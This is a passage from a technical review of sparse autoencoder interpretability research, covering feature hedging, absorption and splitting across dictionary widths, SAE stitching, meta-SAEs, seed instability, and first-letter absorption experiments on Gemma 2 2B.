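The first part is the error on inputs with the parent alone, which grows as the latent tilts. The second is the error on inputs with both features, which at first shrinks. With no tilt, the latent describes the parent perfectly and the total error is 0.05. The total is smallest, about 0.038, at a tilt of 13 degrees, where the latent describes both features imperfectly and the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's.

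The mixing depends on how the features are related. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, hedging appeared with a weak sparsity penalty and disappeared with a strong one. When they were negatively correlated, the latent took on a negative component of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. Adding a second latent removed hedging between features that were merely correlated, but for a parent and child feature it would produce absorption instead.

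Dorrell's analysis has a matching result for features that a dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal "dog" direction must include some of the labrador direction, even when the two features are at right angles.

*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing its training. If the old latents had been mixing in features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. On one layer of Google's small Gemma-2-2b model, the shift was much larger in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

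Because of hedging, the latents in a narrow dictionary may not be clean general concepts that a wider one divides. A narrow dictionary's "deception" latent may contain positive components of secrecy and persuasion and a negative component of politeness, because secrecy and persuasion tend to occur with deception and politeness tends not to. A wider dictionary that removes these components corrects the concept as well as refining it. Matryoshka SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because those latents form a narrow dictionary.

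Shi and colleagues observe, however, that a language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a mixed latent describes the model correctly.

### When several children occur together

In all the hierarchies above, only one child was present at a time. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs with several, such as a recipe that mentions apples, bananas and pears. It also uses "absorption" in a different sense. Chanin and colleagues use the word when a child's latent fires in place of the parent's on some inputs, so an alarm on the parent latent would miss those inputs. In *HiPACE*, it means that the children merge into a single parent direction. The alarm would still work, but no latent would distinguish one child from another.

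Their model gives each child a direction $v+\alpha r_i$, where $v$ is shared by the whole family, $r_i$ belongs to that child alone, and $\alpha$ is the size of the individual part. The penalty is a fixed cost $\lambda$ for every active latent, regardless of how strongly it fires. If $k$ children are present, there are two simple ways to describe them. Using one latent for each child costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Using only a parent latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when the penalty exceeds

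$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

Suppose three children are present and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At a penalty of 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with three child latents and 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 with the parent latent, so separate latents are better. At a penalty of 0.5, the losses are 1.5 and 1.25, so the parent is better. If only one child is present, the parent latent is never better, because it also uses one latent but leaves an error.

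Whether a hierarchy collapses into specialized latents or a general one may therefore depend on how often its members occur together. If most deceptive passages contain only one kind of deception, specialized latents reduce the sparsity penalty. If fraud, bluffing and flattery usually appear in the same passage, a strong penalty could favor a general latent.

The evidence for the exact threshold is limited. Zhang and colleagues found that the threshold predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that test compared the losses of the same two strategies, so it mostly checked the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs, the changeover came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts, a mixture the formula leaves out.

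Zhang and colleagues also tested SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, comparing how closely decoder directions matched the parents and children of word families. The families they held out for the final test followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another. These correlations support a ranking of families but not a particular threshold. They also argue that hedging can't explain the result, because the latents' encoder and decoder directions nearly match. But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so a close match doesn't rule it out.

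### Concepts that need more than one direction

A feature may also occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week do if a model arranges them around a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many latents such a feature needs. Let the feature have $d$ dimensions and let its points lie at distance $t$ from zero. If at most $k$ latents can be active, with $k$ smaller than $d$, then reconstructing every point to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

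$$N\ \ge\ C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. For a circle and one active latent, the number grows in proportion to accuracy. Since latents only fire positively, an error of 10% of the radius takes 32 of them, spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. An error of 1% takes 315. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction, pointing left, right, up and down.

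An L1 penalty favors the wheel even when two latents may fire. A point halfway between "right" and "up" incurs a penalty of 1.41 times the radius with those two latents, but only 1 times the radius with a single latent pointing straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the small set of perpendicular directions isn't a minimum of the loss, because turning a spare latent toward a diagonal lowers the loss. They argue that this continues until every point has a latent within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$, so a weaker penalty or a stronger feature leads to finer division. The proof assumes an ideal encoder and a feature spread evenly in all directions. It shows that a path of decreasing loss exists, but not that training must follow it.

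Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in training. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space and trained five standard kinds of SAE with 256 latents. The SAEs divided each shape among tens to hundreds of latents, with neighboring latents nearly parallel.

The outcome also depends on how many latents may be active. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on mixtures of known curved shapes, or manifolds, and varied that number. With very few active latents, the shapes broke into pieces. With about four, a small group of latents often covered a whole shape, much as two axes cover a plane. With more, many redundant latents fired together, some covering large regions and others small ones. They call this last pattern dilution and also find it in SAEs trained on language models. *Can SAEs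 Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the company where much of it took place, gives an example in which one latent fires on cold weather and another on extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature curve.

Latents that divide a smooth curve differ from latents for distinct kinds, such as algebra and geometry. Shifting all the boundaries along the curve slightly would work just as well, so the data doesn't determine where one latent's region ends and the next begins. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents. If a language model represented the severity of harm along a smooth curve, a larger dictionary might divide it into minor, serious and extreme harm. Those latents would be useful labels, but their boundaries would come from the dictionary. It would make more sense to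 ask how value changes along the curve than to ask which latent inherits the value of the old "harm" concept.

### What training finds in a crowded space

Much of this theory describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Plascencia tested a harder version of the parent-and-child problem, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 pairs, of which none, some or all were nested, depending on the run. A typical input had four to eight features present, compared with fewer than one in the four-feature experiment.

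In 200 training runs across ten settings, no SAE recovered all the features. None had a latent that met the definition of a merger between two features, so full absorption didn't appear. In the most successful setting, an average of 3.6% of the features had a closely matching latent. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training in one setting made almost no difference. A further 3,300 runs with a faster training method covered all 165 planned settings. Again, no SAE recovered all the features or merged a pair, although a third of those dictionaries were too narrow to recover everything.

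The share of nested pairs hardly mattered. The SAEs failed even when none of the features formed a hierarchy, so hierarchy cannot be the main cause. The density of the descriptions may help explain the failure. An average input activated between about 75 and 123 latents, counting any nonzero activation, in a space of 64 dimensions. The descriptions were barely sparse, so the gain in sparsity that drives absorption had little chance to shape them.

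The result shows that an SAE can reproduce its inputs almost exactly without finding the features behind them, so good reconstruction scores can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because Plascencia used one set of feature directions and the basic L1 design, without the usual methods for reviving unused latents. Dictionaries for language models also contain many latents that people can recognize, which would be surprising if they were all in the diffuse phase. Still, a proof that the best dictionary absorbs a parent doesn't guarantee that a trained one will.

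### How much comes from the objective

The objective can produce splitting even where the data contain no finer kinds. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2025) in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents describe how the points in each cluster spread out in every direction, but the clusters don't contain hundreds of natural subtypes.

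Changing the objective while keeping the data fixed is a more direct test. Dalili and Mahdavi group latents into blocks and limit the number of active blocks, so a feature with several dimensions can use a whole block without each direction counting separately toward the limit. They prove that, for a single feature, the best solution uses one block and doesn't fragment the feature. On GPT-2 activations, with the same data and amount of training for every design, their method averaged 4.6% absorption on a spelling test, compared with 11.4% for the best standard design. The language model was the same throughout, so much of the absorption must have come from how the SAEs were trained.

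Whether and how far features split still depends on the data. In the four-feature experiment, independent features stayed intact. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the best dictionary could give every data point its own latent, but it gains nothing from having more latents than there are distinct directions in the data, measured from a central point. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on cross-shaped data, only four became active, one for each arm.

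Geometry also limits which divisions are possible. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a single latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can separate them. If white lies were in the middle of the region for deception, surrounded by other kinds of deception, no latent could fire on all the other kinds but not on white lies. Requiring several latents to fire together wouldn't help. Absorption is possible in the four-feature experiment because the child has its own direction, so a flat boundary can separate its cases from the parent's other cases.

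Dictionaries split concepts mainly because of the training objective, while the data determine which splits reduce the loss. Neither the objective nor the data depends on what the language model uses a concept for.

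## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes on one language model

Researchers do not choose the features of a real language model, so they have no list to check latents against. Instead, they look for latents in wider dictionaries that seem to descend from latents in narrower ones, and their results depend heavily on the criterion they use for descent.

### Base64 and mathematical prose

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, all trained on a one-layer language model. One of their clearest examples is base64, which encodes computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The middle dictionary had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the largest had many more.

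Two of the three latents were easy to label, because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. Both made much the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent gave far less weight to further digits. This is probably because two digits in a row would normally form one token, so something other than a digit almost always follows a single-digit token.

The third latent had no obvious rule at first. One clue was the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The strings that activated this latent most strongly contained stretches that decode into plain text, while the top strings for the other two latents contained none. Bricken and colleagues had not expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64 at all.

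Technical writing split in a similar way. In a one-layer model, researchers can read a latent's contribution to the next word almost directly from its decoder direction, and the finer latents favored different words:

| Width | Latent | Some words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
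| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

These latents differ in when they fire and in what they add to the output, so the split does not arbitrarily divide one concept into interchangeable pieces. This evidence is weaker than evidence from an ablation, because another part of the network might make the same predictions if a latent were removed.

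Bricken and colleagues also drew a graph linking similar latents across dictionaries of successive sizes. They called its structure "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split as the dictionaries grew. In a strict refinement, every finer concept would have exactly one parent. Some of the merging may be an effect of the method, which linked two latents whenever the similarity of their activity exceeded about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers chose that cutoff to keep the graph readable.

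### San Francisco, earthquakes and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, by looking for latents with decoder directions close to one another. A San Francisco latent in the dictionary of 1 million latents corresponded to two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents nearby. The smallest had no equivalent, and even its closest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

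Whether a concept has its own latent depends strongly on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which had a latent. For each concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it, had a language model describe the five latents most active on the last token, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

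In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fired. The shares of unused latents give these approximate thresholds:

| Width | Latents that never fired | Latents that fired | Even chance at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
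| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The relevant frequency could be the concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the language model's. The study could not separate the two because they were very similar.

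Distinctions therefore appear mostly in order of frequency, which is a poor guide to what people value. A common and harmless kind of deception, such as flattery in customer service, could have its own latent long before a rare and dangerous kind does, though a person refining the concept might well start with the dangerous kind.

A model can have a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Several broader latents can also identify something together, as in their example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which are enough to pick out New York City. So the successor to an old concept may be a combination of latents, which a search for single latents would miss.

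### Stitching two dictionaries together

The San Francisco features appear to come from a split and the earthquake features appear to be additions, but this judgment rests on inspecting a few neighborhoods of features. Leask and colleagues developed a more systematic method, SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They applied it to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and to two for Gemma 2 2B.

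The researchers first compare the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with those in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If a latent's highest similarity is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), they call it novel. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent, meaning that it describes something the smaller dictionary already covers.

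They then check this sorting by adding latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time. New information should reduce the reconstruction error, whereas information that the dictionary already has would count twice and should increase it. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the results of adding each of 1,536 latents to the dictionary of 768:

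| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

The sorting works well for novel latents, 96% of which reduced the error, but less well for reconstruction latents, 32% of which also reduced it. One novel latent fired on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.35 and concerned words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller dictionary was also noticeably worse at reconstructing text containing "make sure". Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

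Reconstruction latents must replace existing latents, because simply adding them would duplicate information already in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that it resembles closely enough, then swap each connected group as a unit, removing the old latents and inserting their counterparts. Most single swaps made the reconstruction slightly worse, but almost all reduced the number of active latents. By adding novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. Some groups contained a new latent that was close to several old ones, which is what composition would produce.

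Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary, but simple geometry suggests why it works. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a deception latent with direction $p$, and the larger one has a fraud latent with direction $\alpha p+\beta c$, where $c$ is the part specific to fraud, $p$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$. On an example of fraud, the smaller dictionary reconstructs only $\alpha p$, which leaves a squared error of $\beta^2$. Adding the fraud latent makes the reconstruction include $\alpha p$ twice, so the squared error becomes $\alpha^2$. Adding the latent therefore helps when $\alpha<\beta$, that is, when its cosine similarity to the deception latent is below about 0.71.

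A novel latent can therefore refine an old concept. If the similarity were 0.6, adding the fraud latent would cut the error from 0.64 to 0.36, and stitching would classify the latent as novel even though every fraud is a deception. The test measures how much new information a latent carries, and a refinement can carry a lot, so the test alone cannot distinguish refinement from expansion. To do that, researchers would have to check whether the cases on which the new latent fires already fell under an old concept.

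### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Reconstruction latents with several parents suggest that some latents in a wide dictionary are combinations. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which learns to rebuild the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder direction in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents.

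A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for random guessing.

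The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a narrow dictionary trained on GPT-2 in the usual way. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. To that extent, the wide dictionary's concepts are built from the narrow dictionary's concepts.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the match is far from complete. The other 45% may be noise or may be what makes each latent specific. For example, a model that stores facts about Einstein must somehow distinguish him from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also trained to favor sparse descriptions, so its parts are no more certain to be basic than the latents they describe.

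*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) turned the method into a training penalty. Training alternates between a dictionary of 20,480 latents and a meta-SAE, and the dictionary's loss increases for every latent that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this reduced co-activation between latents by 7.5% and raised by 7.6% a score for how well short descriptions fit the latents, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The gains are modest, and only 51.6% of matched latents had a better description score than in an ordinary dictionary.

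One of Levinson's examples is a latent for the word "too". The penalized dictionary had separate latents for "too" meaning excessively and "too" meaning also. This differs from splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry, because the two senses of "too" have little in common except their spelling. Suppose a harm latent fired on "kill" both in reports of murder and in instructions to kill a computer process. Splitting it would correct an ambiguity, and nobody would expect the computing sense to inherit the value of the murder sense.

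### True features or composites

These results fit two opposing views of what a wide dictionary finds. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a small dictionary summarizes an ideal set of fine-grained features. In their explanation, related latents cluster because features with similar effects on the output, such as several that fire on periods and all predict a capital letter, should have similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents then covers each cluster with a single latent. On this view, a small dictionary gives a rough but correct picture, so the choice of width matters less than it might seem.

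Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argues that the basic features are more general and that the sparsity penalty produces the finer latents by combining them. The model might represent "the current word is 'the'" and "this is mathematical prose" separately, in which case a single latent for "the" in mathematical prose combines two features. A wider dictionary has room for longer combinations, so it can add a third feature, "the topic is topology". On this account, the latents in wider dictionaries look like more precise concepts because they combine more of the features the model already represents.

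The composite view also predicts that rare features may have no latent, because latents used for frequent combinations are unavailable for them. The dictionary with eleven San Francisco latents lacks latents for some 40% of London boroughs, which would fit this prediction. It would also fit the other view if San Francisco appears more often in the data and has more features about it.

Most of the evidence is also consistent with both views. Related latents could have similar directions because the model packs related features together or because composites share a part. The machine-learning and algebra latents make distinct predictions, but the sum of "the" and "machine learning" would also make "the dataset" more likely. Till would expect a meta-SAE to find shared parts, but clusters of similar true features would have shared parts too.

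Till proposed adding a penalty for decoder directions that are not at right angles. If the model's features are general and nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely affect the reconstruction, and the dictionary should contain the general concepts plus some rare ones that composites had displaced. If the features come in tight clusters, the reconstruction should become much worse. A reader of the post tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to about 18. This result slightly favors Till's view, but it comes from a single quick experiment that didn't check whether rare features appeared.

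The base64 split suggests that both views may be right about different latents. "Letter" and "digit" apply to all kinds of text, so a latent for digits in base64 could easily be a composite of two general features. The latent for base64 that encodes plain text is harder to explain this way, because the distinction makes no sense outside base64. The model must have learned something specific to that context, so this latent is the better candidate for a real refinement.

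The same question applies to deception. "Deception in an exam" may combine two concepts that the model uses everywhere, but telling a bluff from a lie may require a concept that applies only within deception. Telling a bluff from a lie is also more likely to require a new decision about value.

It would help to know whether the finer latents affect the network differently. Shi and colleagues discussed a split in GPT-2 small and found no study that had established distinct causal roles for the resulting latents.

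### Whether the children fire together

A reader proposed a simpler test in the discussion of *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Suppose one latent splits into three. If the three rarely fire on the same token, they are alternatives, and the old latent is the general concept above them in a taxonomy. If they often fire together in varying mixtures, they are more like the red, green and blue values that define a color. The old concept corresponds to a region of the activation space, and the new latents are coordinates within it.

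The comparison must allow for chance. Levinson uses the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two latents fire together exactly as often as they would if they were independent. Suppose a fraud latent and a bluffing latent each fire on 100 of 10,000 passages. If they were independent, they would be expected to share one passage. If they share 60, phi is about 0.6, which suggests coordinates. If they share none, phi is about −0.01, the lowest possible value for latents that fire this rarely, which suggests a taxonomy.

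The reader suggested the days of the week as a check and predicted that a weekday latent would split into three latents spanning a plane before it split into seven. According to the reply, a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary became separate latents for the individual days in the 49,152-latent dictionary, and its direction was close to the average of theirs. The larger dictionary also had three latents that each covered several days. Because these existed alongside the single-day latents, they don't confirm the predicted intermediate stage.

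Weekdays also show that the test cannot distinguish a taxonomy from a finely divided curve, since either would produce latents that rarely fire together. Latents for Monday and Tuesday seldom fire on the same token, so the test would place them in a taxonomy, even though the days may lie around a circle that the SAE has cut into narrow pieces.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* points out that the sparsity penalty also discourages children from firing together. Some of the separation between them may therefore come from the SAE, even when the model mixes the concepts freely. Finding children that often fire together despite the penalty would be more informative.

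Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* comes closest to a broad version of the test. In GPT-2 small, some latents fired together in clusters that mapped out interpretable regions of the activation space, although most could still be understood individually. As dictionary width grew, the clusters became smaller and less common, so the latents behaved less like coordinates and more like separate categories.

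Arithmetic alone should produce part of that trend. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while width rose from 768 to 98,304. The average latent fired on about 4.6% of tokens in the narrowest dictionary and 0.04% in the widest, so two latents would fire together by chance far less often in the wider dictionaries, even if their concepts were unrelated. A fall in raw co-occurrence is therefore weak evidence about ontology unless it is compared with this baseline.

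### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

Some of the apparent effect of width could also come from the seed, the value that determines the random numbers training starts from. Training with a different seed can produce a different dictionary of the same width.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports how many latents SAEs share when they differ only in their seeds. Each latent in one dictionary was paired with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M at a width of about 32,000, and 30% for Llama 3 8B at a width of about 131,000. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary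 still appeared in none of the others.

The unshared latents were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the other dictionary had no equivalent. A single training run therefore misses many reasonable concepts. Overlap also fell as dictionaries became wider, whereas it should have risen if they were approaching one complete set of true features. Longer training did increase the overlap.

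SAE design makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match, with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7, in the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents, and these had similar values of L0:

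| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 design is the most reproducible and the least accurate. Its reproducibility helps explain a result that seems to contradict Paulo and Belrose. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width and found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. They used an L1 penalty and compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test.

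That result is also a control for stitching. About 6% of latents lacked a match between dictionaries of equal width, compared with 43% when width doubled from 768 to 1,536, so the added width must account for most of the novel latents in that case. The same claim would be much harder to defend for TopK dictionaries on a large model, where changing only the seed can replace more than half of the latents by the stricter test.

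Unstable latents seem to have less effect on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable and unstable latents, using four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Switching off the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable ones.

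Together, the unstable latents of one dictionary occupy nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, so they are not pure noise. The seed mostly affects how the SAE divides that region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

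In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received convincing descriptions. Stability therefore reflects something the language model has learned, while a good description may not. But stability doesn't prove that a latent is a basic unit, since the dictionaries could learn the same composite in every run.

More training reduces instability only up to a point. In the TopK experiment, the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match. After 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction therefore becomes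 good well before the set of concepts settles, and a researcher who stops early could mistake the effects of unfinished training for a split.

*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to training the encoder and decoder independently. It reports that aligning them makes dictionaries from different seeds more similar, for both ReLU and TopK designs.

### What counts as the same latent

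All these figures depend on a definition of similarity. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity in latents' decoder directions, in the inputs on which they fire, and in the effects of removing them. They prove that even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly, two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles.

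They divide each latent among several counterparts instead of matching latents one to one. They give every latent a weight, its average squared activity, and compute how to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other with the smallest total penalty, where moves between dissimilar latents are penalized more. The result gives the share of each old latent that goes to each new one. This resembles de Blanc's map between old and new states, which also doesn't depend on names.

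The shares are easy to interpret in an idealized split. Suppose latents for fraud, bluffing and white lies replace a deception latent, never overlap, and carry 50%, 30% and 20% of its weight. The method assigns exactly those shares, and the similarity in activity between the parent and each child is the square root of the child's share, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. With a fixed similarity threshold of 0.7, only fraud would count as a successor, even though the split is perfect. A fixed threshold can easily miss the small children of a large concept, which may include the most important ones.

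In absorption, part of the old latent's weight goes to the specific latent that now fires in its place, and that part equals the share absorbed. Both results assume that only these latents are available. In a full dictionary, thousands of others could receive some of the same weight, and the main experiments compare dictionaries trained from different seeds, so the method's accuracy on real splits between widths is not yet known.

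Similarity of effects is the measure closest to behavioral role, but it can also mislead. Suvorikova and colleagues compare how removing each latent changes the output on each input. If the rest of the network responds linearly, this similarity can't exceed the similarity in activity. Fraud and bluffing latents that never fire together would score zero, even if each changed the output in the same way whenever it fired. To find out whether a child has inherited its parent's role, researchers have to compare the two on the inputs that the child took over.

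## Where an absorbed concept's effect goes

Spelling suits this comparison because a word's first letter is unambiguous. Chanin and colleagues looked for first-letter latents, such as "starts with S", in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its own models. They used the Gemma 2 2B SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and examined what happens on the words that a first-letter latent misses.

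### The first-letter task

Each prompt gives the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma 2 2B does this well for tokens of any length. The researchers recorded the activation on the word itself and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

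They scored probes and latents by F1, which combines precision (how often a detector is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A latent with 90% precision and 74% recall, for example, has an F1 of 0.81. No SAE matched the probes. The first-letter latents were precise but missed many words in dictionaries with a low L0, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 found more words but also fired on wrong ones.

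To measure a latent's effect on spelling, the researchers used logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Their measure is the logit of the correct letter, $g_y$, minus the average logit of the other 25:

$$m=g_y-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y}g_l$$

They then ablated latents on the word and recorded how far $m$ fell.

### The word "short"

Latent 6510, in a layer-3 dictionary of 16,000 latents, fires on most words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, responding to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Anyone labeling latent 1085 from its examples would call it "short" and have no reason to connect it with spelling.

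The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, compared with about 0.6 for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 divides the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by about 400. Ablating latent 6510 had no effect on this word because its activity was already zero.

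The model might simply need to know which word it is looking at before it can spell it, in which case the S component of latent 1085 would be irrelevant. To check, Chanin and colleagues divided the latent's decoder direction $d$ into a part along the probe's direction $\hat p$ and a remainder $r$:

$$d=(d\cdot\hat p)\,\hat p+r$$

When the researchers removed the S component from the latent and repeated the ablation, which now deleted only $r$, the large effect disappeared. The S component accounts for nearly all of the latent's effect on spelling, although it makes up only 0.12², or 1.4%, of the squared length of the direction.

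On "short", the behavioral role of "starts with S" moves to latent 1085, which has a different label. A map from old concepts to new ones could easily miss this move. A similarity threshold of 0.7, like the one in the stitching experiments, would never connect latent 1085 with the letter S. Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model represents about the word, so deleting it to remove the letter would remove that too. A rule that referred to the S direction would survive this change better than one that referred to latent 6510.

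### Measuring splitting and absorption

Shi and colleagues point out that the interventions on "short" establish absorption for one latent in one dictionary. To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues needed a measure they could apply to hundreds of dictionaries and that would distinguish absorption from ordinary splitting.

They detect splitting with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe limited to *k* latents. They first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that favors using few of them, then train a new probe on only the *k* latents with the largest weights. If allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as another piece of the concept. In one layer-0 dictionary, F1 for the letter L rose by about 0.08 when *k* went from 1 to 2, because the concept had split into capital and lowercase L. Each further latent added less than 0.01. For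 N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01.

Absorption barely affects this test's result. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S, the main latent fires on 700 of them, and a "short" latent fires on four more. Recall rises by 0.4 percentage points, so F1 rises by far less than 0.03.

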